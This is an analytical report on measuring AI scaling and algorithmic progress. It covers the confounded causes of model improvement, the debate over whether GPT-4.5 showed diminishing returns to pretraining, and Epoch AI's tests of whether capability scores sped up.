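| 4 | 1,000× | version 4 | version 4 | version 4 | 130 |
| 5 | 10,000× | version 5 | version 5 | version 5 | 140 |

Each step adds 10 points, so the four effects of one step must add up to 10. The runs contain no other information about the effects. Each row of the next table is a set of effects that fits all five runs exactly.

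| Compute | Data | Architecture | Post-training | Forecast for run 6 if all four advance | Forecast if only compute advances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 150 | 144 |
| 0 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 150 | 140 |

The rows range from compute causing all of the improvement, at the top, to causing none of it, at the bottom. If the developer advances all four factors again, every row predicts 150, so more runs of the same kind, however many, cannot favour any row. The predictions differ only for a run with ten times the compute and nothing else improved, which a developer has little commercial reason to make.

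Possible causes are not perfectly correlated across real training runs, but small departures from perfect correlation do little to separate their effects. If two causes have a correlation of 0.95 across the runs, the variance of each estimated effect is about 10 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.99, it is about 50 times as large, so an analyst would need about 50 times as many runs for the same precision.

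The estimate may also depend on one unusual run. Suppose run 5 had used 100,000 times the compute, one extra step, while everything else advanced as usual. A score of 147 would imply that a step of compute is worth 7 points and the other three causes together are worth 3. But if luck added 3 of those points, a step of compute is worth 4 and the other three causes 6.

### A run that falls short by a factor of three

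In another invented case, a developer trains a model with a new recipe and 10 times the compute of its predecessor. Small experiments suggested that the new recipe is three times as compute-efficient, so the developer expects 30 times the effective compute. The model performs only as well as the old recipe would with 10 times the compute. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, the reducible loss falls by 11% instead of the expected 16%.

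The increase in effective compute is a product:

recipe gain × 10^γ × data factor × execution factor = 10

γ measures the returns to compute and normally equals 1. The data factor is below 1 if the new data are worse than the old, and the execution factor is below 1 if a fault or a poor setting wasted some of the run. Each row below satisfies the equation. The last column shows how much effective compute would grow if the developer used the same recipe and increased compute tenfold again.

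| Explanation | Recipe gain | γ | Data factor | Execution factor | Next tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recipe added nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10× |
| Returns to compute fell | 3 | 0.52 | 1 | 1 | 3.3× |
| The data were weaker | 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 10×, or 30× with data as good as before |
| The run was flawed | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 30× if the flaw does not recur |

An exponent of 0.52 means that ten times the compute had only the effect expected from 3.3 times. Mixtures of the causes also fit the result, such as a recipe gain of 1.7 times with an exponent of 0.77. Scaling has weakened only if the explanation in the second row, or a mixture that includes it, is correct. The explanations lead to forecasts for the next run that differ by a factor of nine.

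### Splitting the causes with many models

Outsiders cannot repeat a frontier run with one thing changed. Most instead pool models from many developers and hope that compute and training recipes vary independently enough across the sample to tell their effects apart.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) made the standard early attempt in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They gathered test losses on standard text datasets for over 400 models published between 2012 and 2023, of which about 231 came with enough information to use. They took the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues and multiplied model size and data by factors that grow exponentially with publication year, which serves as a proxy for the training recipe. If a later model does better than an earlier one of the same size with the same amount of data, they count the difference as algorithmic progress.

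They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency per year (1.8 to 6.3). The interval assumes that their preferred formula is right. When they pooled the ten best of about 90 formulas, it widened to 1.5 to 17.6 months, or 256-fold to 1.6-fold per year.

Ho and colleagues also tested whether the rate of progress changed at the start of any year from 2016 to 2020. Only the 2017 cutoff gave a pronounced difference. They did not consider this strong evidence of a speed-up, and they warned that the method could miss weaker changes. They attributed much of their uncertainty to better algorithms and larger runs having arrived together. They also could not separate better data from better use of data, which takes an experiment that pairs each model with each dataset, like one that Patel and Han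 published in 2026.

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) raised a more basic objection. The method estimates the returns to scale partly by comparing large and small models from the same year, which works only if the larger models do not have systematically better or worse recipes. But developers choose how much to spend after seeing how well their algorithms do in small experiments. If developers with better recipes also use more data, the method attributes the recipes' gains to the data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If they use less data, it overestimates progress. In simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between recipe quality and data produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced an estimate of 93%.

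The bias may be large. Experiments that hold the recipe fixed give a data exponent of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. Whitfill calculates that Ho and colleagues may have overstated progress ninefold, or sevenfold using the exponent of 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues originally published, but calls the ninefold figure a first pass. Ho and colleagues attribute their low exponent to the scale of the models in their sample.

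*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* deals with this problem by estimating the returns to compute only within families of models that share a recipe, in this case three generations of Meta's Llama models with four sizes in each. It then applies the average return to all frontier models and attributes the rest of their improvement to software, meaning better algorithms and data. The resulting estimate is a sixfold gain in efficiency a year, but the three families separately give 5-fold, 4-fold and 20-fold gains, and the full range of uncertainty is 1-fold to 50-fold. The method also assumes that a better recipe does not change the returns to compute.

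Differences between developers explain some of the remaining variation. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed the scores of 809 models from 2022 to 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. It split each score into the effects of compute, release period, developer and the individual model. Progress shared by the whole field was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute between the first and last of three periods, which were roughly a year and a half apart. After adjustment for compute, period and developer, the model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as the model at the 10th. GPT-4.5 was less efficient relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B was relative to Meta's.

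If these leftover effects follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a typical model deviates from its expected efficiency by a factor of about four. More than one model in five would then fall short by a factor of three or more, like the run in the example, even if returns to compute had not changed. The chance is probably lower for a frontier run, because developers prepare those more carefully, the sample includes many smaller and more specialised models, and the leftover effects include errors in the compute figures.

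Other estimates vary even more. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) draws a line through the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute. It estimates that, with post-training included, efficiency rose 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the literature and finds that published estimates, including their error bars, range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that agree on a halving time of six to eight months, but one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

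The effect of post-training is easier to isolate when two models have equally good base models, like GPT-4o and o3. Lorica attributes much of the gap between their capability scores to reinforcement learning. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) applied the same idea to open-weight reasoning models. Among models with equal base-model loss, capability scores rose 52% as fast as the overall trend for the best open-weight reasoning models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The rest of the trend still mixes the effects of pretraining compute, data and architecture, and Ivanov says the figure may not apply to closed models.

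### Recipes whose value depends on scale

The sum of effects so far relies on the assumption that a recipe improves compute efficiency by the same factor at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this experimentally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They define the gain from a new algorithm as a function f(C), where the new algorithm needs compute C/f(C) to reach the loss that the old one reaches with C. A constant f gives a level shift, while an f that grows with C makes the line steeper.

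They compared the Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, with the LSTM, an older network that processes text one token at a time. The reducible loss fell with an exponent of 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The gain therefore grows in proportion to

C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) = C^0.28

and nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. They measured a gain of 7.9-fold at a reducible loss of 3.4 and 29-fold at 2.5. In contrast, replacing four components of the Transformer with older versions barely changed its exponent.

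Extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, these results imply a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. The switch to Transformers and the better balance between model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale, and the value of both changes grows with compute. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold. Much of the progress that earlier studies attributed to time may therefore have come from using more compute on a few older inventions. If so, slower growth in compute would also slow measured algorithmic progress, even if researchers were just as inventive.

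The extrapolation runs from around 2 × 10^17 FLOP to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The lower figure is the 6ND estimate for the largest models, which had 29 million parameters, and the higher one is the compute for the 2023 figure. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction shifts the total from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860. The precise total is therefore not very reliable, but a small difference in exponents is enough to change a recipe's value greatly at frontier scale.

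Such a difference makes it impossible to separate the recipe's contribution from that of compute, even with perfect measurements. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives invented figures for mixture of experts, an architecture that uses only part of the network for each token. In this example, it multiplies effective compute by 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by 4 at 10^25. The table shows the resulting effective compute, with the old recipe at 10^20 FLOP set to 1.

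| | 10^20 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Old recipe | 1 | 100,000 |
| New recipe | 1.1 | 400,000 |

Going from the small run with the old recipe (top left) to the large run with the new recipe (bottom right) multiplies effective compute by 400,000. If the analyst counts the change in compute first, compute contributes a factor of 100,000 and the recipe a factor of 4. If the analyst counts the recipe first, it contributes a factor of 1.1 and compute about 364,000. Both calculations are correct. A developer actually made only these two runs, and an analyst who has seen only them cannot tell that the recipe's value depends on scale. Seeing this requires the other two runs in the table. The small run with the new recipe costs little, but developers don't want to spend a frontier budget on a large run with an outdated recipe, so they extrapolate the old scaling law instead.

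The ambiguity matters less between runs of similar size. In another of Davidson's examples, a 2026 model uses three times the compute of its 2025 predecessor, and the new recipe improves efficiency by a factor of about 3.3 at the new scale and 2.5 at the old one. Davidson expects scale-dependence to add little to developers' estimates because they probably compare runs only months apart. It can add more to the estimates of outside studies that span a decade.

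In the example of the disappointing run, the expected factor of three came from small experiments. If the recipe gives a threefold gain at small scale and none at the frontier, then "the recipe added nothing" and "returns to compute fell" describe the same fact. Ho and colleagues thought that some tokenizers and training settings might lose their benefit in this way as models grow.

A correctable mistake can also look like weaker returns to compute. Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any extra compute into model size. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for how much compute this advice wastes if the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues is true. According to the formula, a developer following the advice uses 1.8 times as much compute as necessary at 10^21 FLOP, 7 times as much at 10^23 and 46 times as much at 10^25. Between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, each tenfold increase in compute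 would have the effect of only a fourfold one, close to the 3.3 in the example. An observer who did not know how the developer had divided its compute between model size and data would conclude that scaling had weakened, when the developer only needed to train a smaller model on more data.

Even the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models. The models' efficiency advantage grows by about 63% a year over an LSTM but stays at a factor of two over an ordinary Transformer, in which case the rate of progress is zero.

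### What developers do not publish

Developers know many facts about their runs that outsiders must guess. Kaplan writes that labs rarely share data such as pretraining losses, and Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's figures gives competitors a clearer picture of its position. The missing facts bias estimates of trends in different directions.

Training compute is often secret. If an analyst overestimates the compute of a late run, the run appears to have used its compute poorly, which looks like a slowdown. Underestimating it makes progress appear to speed up. Estimates that cover only pretraining become too low as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning. Random errors in the estimates also flatten the fitted slope. If true compute typically varies by a factor of 10 around its average and the estimates err by a factor of 3, the estimated returns to compute will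 be about 19% too low, and a model that includes dates will tend to attribute the difference to the recipe.

Release dates distort charts that use the calendar, such as Cotra and Denain's chart of OpenAI's pretraining loss. A constant delay between training and release shifts the whole line to the right without changing its slope. A shrinking delay makes progress look faster than it was, and a lengthening delay makes it look slower. For example, if the delay falls from nine months to three over a year of training runs, twelve months of progress appear within six months of releases, and the pace seems to double.

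Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, makes the training recipe look better than it is. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. A chart that includes only the student's compute would show a 33-fold gain in efficiency. If distillation becomes more common late in a series, the trend in capabilities against compute bends upwards. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models for this reason, but an analyst can do this only where the developer has disclosed the teacher.

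Many developers train a model that is smaller than the compute-optimal size on more data, because a small model is cheaper to run. This lowers the performance they get from a given amount of training compute. Under the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, a model with a tenth of the optimal parameters and ten times the optimal data only matches the loss of an optimal model trained with about a fifth of the compute. When more developers train this way, the trend therefore looks like diminishing returns, and when they go back to optimal sizes, it looks like a breakthrough. If a model is also distilled, the distillation introduces an error in the opposite direction, and the two errors may not cancel.

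Failed runs that a developer never releases make scaling look more reliable than it is. If failures become more frequent at larger scales, the released models overstate the returns to compute and can hide a slowdown. When progress is plotted by date, leaving out the failures can also make it appear to speed up later. In gw's explanation of the bend in OpenAI's loss, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, until a model codenamed Spud around March 2026. A chart without the failed attempts shows slow progress and then a sudden acceleration, although the research behind the later gains had already begun during the slow years.

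## Did GPT-4.5 show diminishing returns to pretraining?

GPT-4.5 is the best-known real case of a frontier run that seemed to fall short. It was OpenAI's largest model when it came out in February 2025. Many users found it disappointing, and OpenAI ended developers' access to it within five months. For the next year and a half, some people cited it as evidence that pretraining had reached a plateau, and others replied that it had performed as well as a run of its size should. Neither side could see the base model's loss until OpenAI published it in November 2026.

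### From the first reports to the release

In November 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Some OpenAI staff doubted that it was reliably better than its predecessor at coding. Bloomberg published similar accounts of new models at Google and Anthropic within days. The reports relied on anonymous insiders and seldom made clear whether loss had stopped following its scaling law or the finished models had impressed people less.

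Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start another company, told Reuters the same month that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In a December talk at the NeurIPS conference, he said that pretraining "as we know it" would end, because computing power keeps growing while there is only one internet to train on. This forecast implies that developers will run short of good text, but a scaling law could still hold for those who have enough.

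OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the model had never shown the step change in performance across all tasks that the company hoped for, and that OpenAI appeared to have chosen the name to signal a modest improvement on GPT-4o. A more ordinary explanation for the name is the model's scale. OpenAI staff later said that each whole number in the GPT series stood for roughly a hundredfold increase in scale, so half a number stands for a tenfold one.

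OpenAI presented GPT-4.5 as an advance in unsupervised learning, its term for learning to predict text. The company treated reasoning as a separate line of development, which had produced o1 and o3-mini. Sam Altman, the chief executive, warned on the day of the release that the model would not "crush benchmarks".

### Compute, scores and price

OpenAI has not published the compute of GPT-4 or GPT-4.5. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a tenfold increase would bring GPT-4.5 to about 2 × 10^26. It is unclear what the tenfold figure includes. In a recorded discussion in April 2025, members of the training team said the model had reached ten times GPT-4's effective compute, which counts improvements in the training recipe as well as extra operations. Others took the figure to mean raw compute. Estimates of the model's size are even less reliable. The Algorithmic Bridge's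 *GPT-4.5 Feels Like a Letdown But It’s OpenAI’s Biggest Bet Yet* inferred from the high price that the model was very large and repeated a guess of 10 to 15 trillion parameters, but called the exercise pure speculation.

How strong GPT-4.5's benchmark results looked depended heavily on the comparison. The first two rows below come from *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025), and the rest are OpenAI's launch figures.

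| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, short factual questions (share of made-up answers, lower is better) | 61.8% | 37.1% | 80.3% |
| Aider polyglot, code editing | 23.1% | 45% | 60.4% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

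GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every row of the table. It lost to o3-mini, a much smaller reasoning model, on everything except factual knowledge. OpenAI's testers preferred its answers to GPT-4o's 57% of the time on everyday questions and 63% of the time on professional ones, a clear but moderate margin.

GPT-4.5 cost developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, which was 30 and 15 times the price of GPT-4o and two and a half times the launch price of GPT-4. At the release, OpenAI wrote that it was still deciding whether to keep offering such an expensive model to developers. On 14 April it released GPT-4.1, which it described as similar or better on many tasks at much lower cost, and announced that API access to GPT-4.5 would end on 14 July.

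### The case that returns had fallen

The philosopher Toby Ord made the most general argument in a January 2025 essay on what Ord called the scaling paradox. AI had improved impressively as developers scaled it up, yet the scaling laws that inspired the spending describe very poor returns. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05 for compute, halving the loss takes 2^20 (about a million) times as much compute. Ord accepted that the laws had held but argued that people had mistaken their regularity for efficiency.

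GPT-4.5 fitted this picture well and gave critics more specific evidence. It scored 137.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in the table that Epoch AI publishes with its trend estimates. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small model released three weeks earlier that cost developers 10 cents per million input tokens, scored 135.8. A March 2025 update of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, scored 137.1. DeepSeek's published figures for parameters and tokens imply about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining, perhaps a sixtieth of what GPT-4.5 used. Critics reasoned that the extra compute had achieved almost nothing, since GPT-4.5 led these models by less than two points.

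However, comparisons across developers mix the effect of scale with differences in recipe. DeepSeek used a newer architecture and trained its model partly on the outputs of its own reasoning models, and Google has used larger models to teach its Flash models. These scores are good evidence that there were cheaper ways to reach 137 points in early 2025, but we can't tell from them how much worse GPT-4.5 would have been with a tenth of the compute and everything else the same.

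The training team supplied some of the critics' evidence. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, a summary of the April discussion, quotes the team as saying that compute no longer limited the best models it could produce, and that good data had become scarcer than compute. The team estimated that language models need about 100,000 times as much data as people do to learn the same things, and expected future progress to come from many small improvements in data efficiency. This agrees with Sutskever's forecast, and it means a disappointing result could reflect weak data instead of weak returns to compute.

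### The replies

OpenAI's main reply was that the model's loss had fallen as predicted. Mark Chen, one of its research leaders, said in an interview at the release that the model had matched the company's projections. In April the training team described predictable test loss as a defining property of the GPT series, and said that lower loss brings broad gains that are hard to specify, such as common sense and a feel for nuance. Outsiders could not check the claim about loss until late 2026.

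Others argued that people had expected too much of a tenfold increase in compute. The November 2024 reports compared the improvement with the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 67 times as much compute by the usual estimates. On a logarithmic scale, a tenfold increase is only 55% of that. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, extended from Chinchilla to GPT-4's estimated compute, puts the reducible loss on web text at about 0.13 nats. Ten times the compute lowers this to about 0.09. The fall of 0.04 nats makes the true next token about 4% more probable, and nobody should expect users to find that dramatic. Ord's argument rests on the same arithmetic. The two sides disagreed less about the scaling curve than about whether the improvement was worth the money.

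A model's SWE-bench score depends on the software around it, which weakens another point defenders made, that GPT-4.5 solved ten times as many tasks as GPT-4. GPT-4 solved about 3% of the Verified tasks with a simple retrieval program and about 22% with an agent program that let it explore and edit files. GPT-4.5 solved 38%, less than twice the second figure.

The comparison with reasoning models had a more serious flaw, because GPT-4.5 lacked the training that those models receive. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* explains that OpenAI makes reasoning models such as o1 by taking an ordinary base model and training it further with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Comparing GPT-4.5 with o3-mini therefore pits a larger base model against a different kind of post-training, which is little help in judging the value of either base. *Pre-training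 isn't dead, it’s just resting* cites evidence from open-source projects that reinforcement learning works much better on models with more pretraining compute, so part of the benefit of a large base may appear only after that stage. A fair test would have compared reasoning models built on GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o with the same training, but OpenAI never released a reasoning model that it identified as built on GPT-4.5.

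Better post-training can also make a new model look better than its pretraining alone would. A reader commented on the same post that post-training became more effective with each GPT generation, and perhaps more focused on the benchmarks that people watch. Two versions of DeepSeek-V3 show how large this effect might be. They share a base model, but the March 2025 update scored four points higher than the December 2024 original. GPT-4.5 led the November 2024 version of GPT-4o by eight points, so half of that lead could have come from post-training alone.

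### What the scores can separate

GPT-4.5 scored about as well as the trend over time predicted. Nine earlier non-reasoning models in Epoch AI's table, starting with GPT-4, each set a new record. A straight line through their scores, extended to GPT-4.5's release date, gives about 135. GPT-4.5 scored 2.7 points higher, a difference of 1.2 standard errors, while a test at the 5% level would require 2.4 standard errors. There is therefore no sign of a break in either direction. But the line includes the effect of improvements in all developers' training recipes, and the models on it varied widely in size, so it can't be used to predict how much a tenfold increase in compute should add.

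For that, the best public yardstick is again Meta's Llama families, within which the recipe and the data are nearly constant and compute rises in proportion to size. These are the gains in Epoch AI's scores:

| Models compared | Increase in compute | Gain in score | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 to 70 billion parameters | 10× | 15.2 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 to 70 billion | 8.8× | 10.1 | 11 |
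| Llama 3.1, 70 to 405 billion | 5.8× | 3.5 | 5 |

Meta increased the size of these models but not their data, so the formula predicts a shrinking gain, which may look like a plateau in the last row. Each score is also uncertain by several points.

GPT-4.5 scored 11 points higher than the original GPT-4. If it had ten times GPT-4's effective compute, as the training team said, that gain is well within the table's range of 5 to 15 points, and there is no shortfall to explain. If instead it had ten times the raw compute, and OpenAI's recipe improved for two years at the 2.7-fold annual rate that Ho and colleagues estimated for the field, effective compute should have grown 73-fold. The expected gain by the same yardstick is then 9 to 28 points. GPT-4.5 is near the bottom of that range, which would be a mild disappointment with several possible causes.

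One possible explanation for GPT-4.5's score is that its training recipe improved less than the average for the field. Another is the training data, which the team called a limit and which ended in October 2023, sixteen months before the release. A third is that the training run had technical problems. OpenAI had to spread it over several clusters for the first time, and Weights & Biases describes rare faults that took the team a long time to trace, including a bug in a basic summing function. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether any of this made the model worse. The remaining explanation is that returns to compute had fallen, which would produce the same score as the other three.

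The question would have been hard to settle even with a precise measurement of loss. For ten times the compute, the formula predicts that loss on web text would fall by 0.040 nats if the scaling law held, and by 0.022 nats if returns had weakened so much that the extra compute had the effect of only a 3.3-fold increase, as in the invented example earlier. A modest change in the data mix could hide that difference of less than 0.02 nats.

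### GPT-4.5 among OpenAI's published losses

GPT-4.5 stands out in the base-model losses that OpenAI released in November 2026. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in loss, while GPT-4.5 had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, which came out fourteen months later. The post concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning, and that GPT-4.5 was the exception because of its size.

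The lines that Cotra and Denain fitted allow a rough estimate of the lead. If GPT-5.5 lies on those lines, a model with the same loss in February 2025 was about 0.05 nats below the trend for its date. At the pace before 2026, an improvement of that size would have taken over two years. The 0.05 nats is close to the 0.04 nats that the formula gives for a tenfold increase, but the match may be a coincidence, because the formula describes loss on web text and OpenAI measured loss on its own code.

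The order in which the models were released matters more. Compute and training recipes usually improve together, but GPT-5 had a newer recipe and probably less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out a little over five months earlier. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5 used less training compute because OpenAI was getting more from additional post-training on a smaller base model. GPT-5.2 followed in December 2025 and still had a higher loss than GPT-4.5. Unless OpenAI's pretraining recipe got worse during 2025, better methods cannot explain why GPT-4.5 predicted code better, so scale is by far the most likely reason.

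The comparison with GPT-4 is less certain than those with later models because OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. While developing GPT-4.5, the training team already regarded the company's codebase as its best held-out test, and may have made choices that favoured the model on that test. Ord has questioned whether the shape of the whole series is partly an artefact of measurement, though a gradual drift would less easily explain a single model that differs from its neighbours on both sides.

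The series therefore rules out a literal plateau, because a much larger pretraining run in 2024 still lowered OpenAI's loss by an amount that the company's ordinary research did not match until 2026. The series does not show whether the loss fell as far as OpenAI had projected. Checking that would require either the projection itself or the training compute of GPT-4.5 and the models near it in the series, and OpenAI has published neither.

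### Usefulness per dollar

GPT-4.5 was poor value despite its lower loss. GPT-4.1 scored 137.5 on the capabilities index, only 0.1 points below GPT-4.5, and cost $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, about 1/37 and 1/19 of GPT-4.5's prices. OpenAI's reasoning models also scored higher at lower prices per token. The full version of o1 scored 142.7 at $15 and $60, although reasoning models write many more tokens per answer, which narrows the difference in cost.

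OpenAI had good reason at the time to put its next dollar into post-training, even if pretraining was still following its scaling law perfectly. GPT-4.5, a much larger pretrained model, scored about 8 points higher than GPT-4o on Epoch AI's index. Reinforcement learning on a base model with roughly GPT-4o's loss produced o3, which Lorica compares with GPT-4o and which scored about 18 points higher. (These scores differ by a point or two from those given earlier for the same models because Epoch AI recalculates the index as new results come in.)

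Those figures describe the prices and methods of early 2025, and the balance shifted later. GPT-5.5 has about the same base-model loss as GPT-4.5 but scored 158.7, or 21 points higher. Ivanov found that open-weight reasoning models gain 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss, which would account for about 8 of the 21. The one-time switch from ordinary post-training to reasoning presumably explains much of the rest. A base model as strong as GPT-4.5's could evidently support a far more capable product than the one OpenAI sold in 2025, but it is unknown whether reinforcement learning on a model that large would have been affordable then.

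Price is also an imperfect measure of what a large training run is worth. It includes a profit margin, and a model with few users costs more to serve per token because its hardware sits idle part of the time. If OpenAI used GPT-4.5 to teach smaller models, as some outsiders suspected, part of the run's benefit went into products that sold for much less. GPT-4.5 still failed as a product, but these factors make that failure weaker evidence that scaling failed.

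### How the forecasts turned out

The participants in the dispute made forecasts of varying precision. At the end of 2026 they stand as follows.

| Forecast | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Altman, November 2024: there is no wall | Right about capability scores, which kept rising. OpenAI's base-model loss hardly moved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, apart from GPT-4.5, and then fell quickly |
| Sutskever, December 2024: pretraining as then practised will end because data are finite | Wrong if it meant that loss would stop falling. Open if it meant that developers would need new kinds of data, since OpenAI has not said what changed in its recipe |
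| Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, around the start of 2025: the year may pass without a leap as large as a true GPT-5 | A reasonable description of pretraining at OpenAI in 2025. It did not hold for longer |
| OpenAI's training team, April 2025: progress will come from stacking many small gains in data efficiency | Plausible but unconfirmed |
| Raschka, 2025: pretraining is not plateauing, only boring | Right in the long run, and supported by GPT-4.5's own loss |

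Raschka treated the published losses as confirmation, and expects large developers to keep investing in pretraining. "Pause" describes 2025 more accurately. It fits gw's account of OpenAI's two-year failure to scale up pretraining, an account that relies partly on a remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. If that account is right, OpenAI did stall, but those who noticed mistook one company's difficulty in building the next large model for a limit on what a larger model could learn.

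## Did capability scores speed up in 2024 and again in 2025?

OpenAI's base-model loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but the scores of finished models kept rising, and several analysts think the rise sped up. They date one speed-up to 2024 for the whole industry and another to about October 2025 for Anthropic.

### The bend of 2024

Epoch AI looked for the 2024 speed-up in the ECI scores of 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, of which 17 set a record. It fitted a line with one bend to the record scores, tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend, and kept the date with the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024. Record scores rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, about 90% faster. The trend in METR's time horizons sped up by less, becoming 40% faster from October 2024.

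The hinge had a lower BIC than a single line, by an amount equivalent to a Bayes factor of 5.7. Someone who gave a bend even odds beforehand would now put it at 85%, and someone who started at 4 to 1 against would put it at 59%. Epoch AI also resampled the data 2,000 times, and the hinge had the lower BIC in about 80% of the resamples. The 90% intervals were 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date.

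All of that range falls before 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Epoch AI still links the bend to reasoning models, and the mismatch in dates may come from fitting a hinge. The two halves of a hinge have to meet, so it can only fit a sudden jump in September by starting its steeper half some months earlier. In a later analysis, Epoch AI separated the two kinds of model and found that records rose by 14 points a year among reasoning models and by 6 among the others. On the day o1-mini came out, the line for reasoning models is almost 5 points above the other line. Extended backwards, the two lines cross about seven months earlier, in February 2024.

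However, non-reasoning models may also have sped up before reasoning models arrived. Their record score rose by 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, then by 10 points in the 11 months up to GPT-4.5. The small first rise depends heavily on the original GPT-4's score, which is 126.2 in Epoch AI's table, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. OpenAI's June 2023 update of the same model has 121.9. If the original was really closer to 122, the record rose by more than 5 points in those 13 months, which is an ordinary rate.

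Only six of the 17 records precede the bend, and four of those date from December 2021 to March 2022. The score of the oldest, DeepMind's Gopher, could be anywhere from 82 to 110. Epoch AI advises caution with scores from before 2023, but reports that leaving them out does not substantially change its conclusions.

### Eight curves on four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI repeated the exercise with more measures and more curves. Besides the ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon, it built one index from several mathematics benchmarks and another from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems. In both indices, as in the ECI, a model's chance of success depends on the gap between its ability and the difficulty of the question:

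P(correct) = σ(a × (θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The S-shaped function σ turns any number into a probability. For WeirdML V2, Epoch AI first adjusted the scores for lucky guesses and for tasks where a perfect score is impossible.

Epoch AI prepared four versions of each of the four series: the three described earlier (record-setters, main numbered releases and daily interpolated values) and one that assigns each day the latest record. It then fitted eight curves to each version, with t as the time in years since the first model.

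| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Level and slope may both differ for reasoning models |
| Hinge | One line, or two that meet, whichever has the lower BIC | May change once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises, faster for a larger p |
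| Exponential | a + b e^(ct) | Grows by a fixed percentage a year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at the date t₀ |

A flexible curve can always fit the past well, so Epoch AI ranked the curves by how accurately they forecast later scores. It fitted each curve to the models up to a cut-off date and measured the root-mean-square error on later models. Then it moved the cut-off forward by one observation and repeated the process. The earliest cut-offs were January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML V2. Epoch AI calculated errors for several forecast lengths but chose six months as the main one, because a much longer forecast would have left few later models to check it against.

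Across the ECI, time horizons and mathematics, the reasoning split performed best. It showed a one-off jump for reasoning models, followed by a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. Several of the accelerating curves also performed well on each measure separately, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. All four ways of preparing the data led to much the same conclusions.

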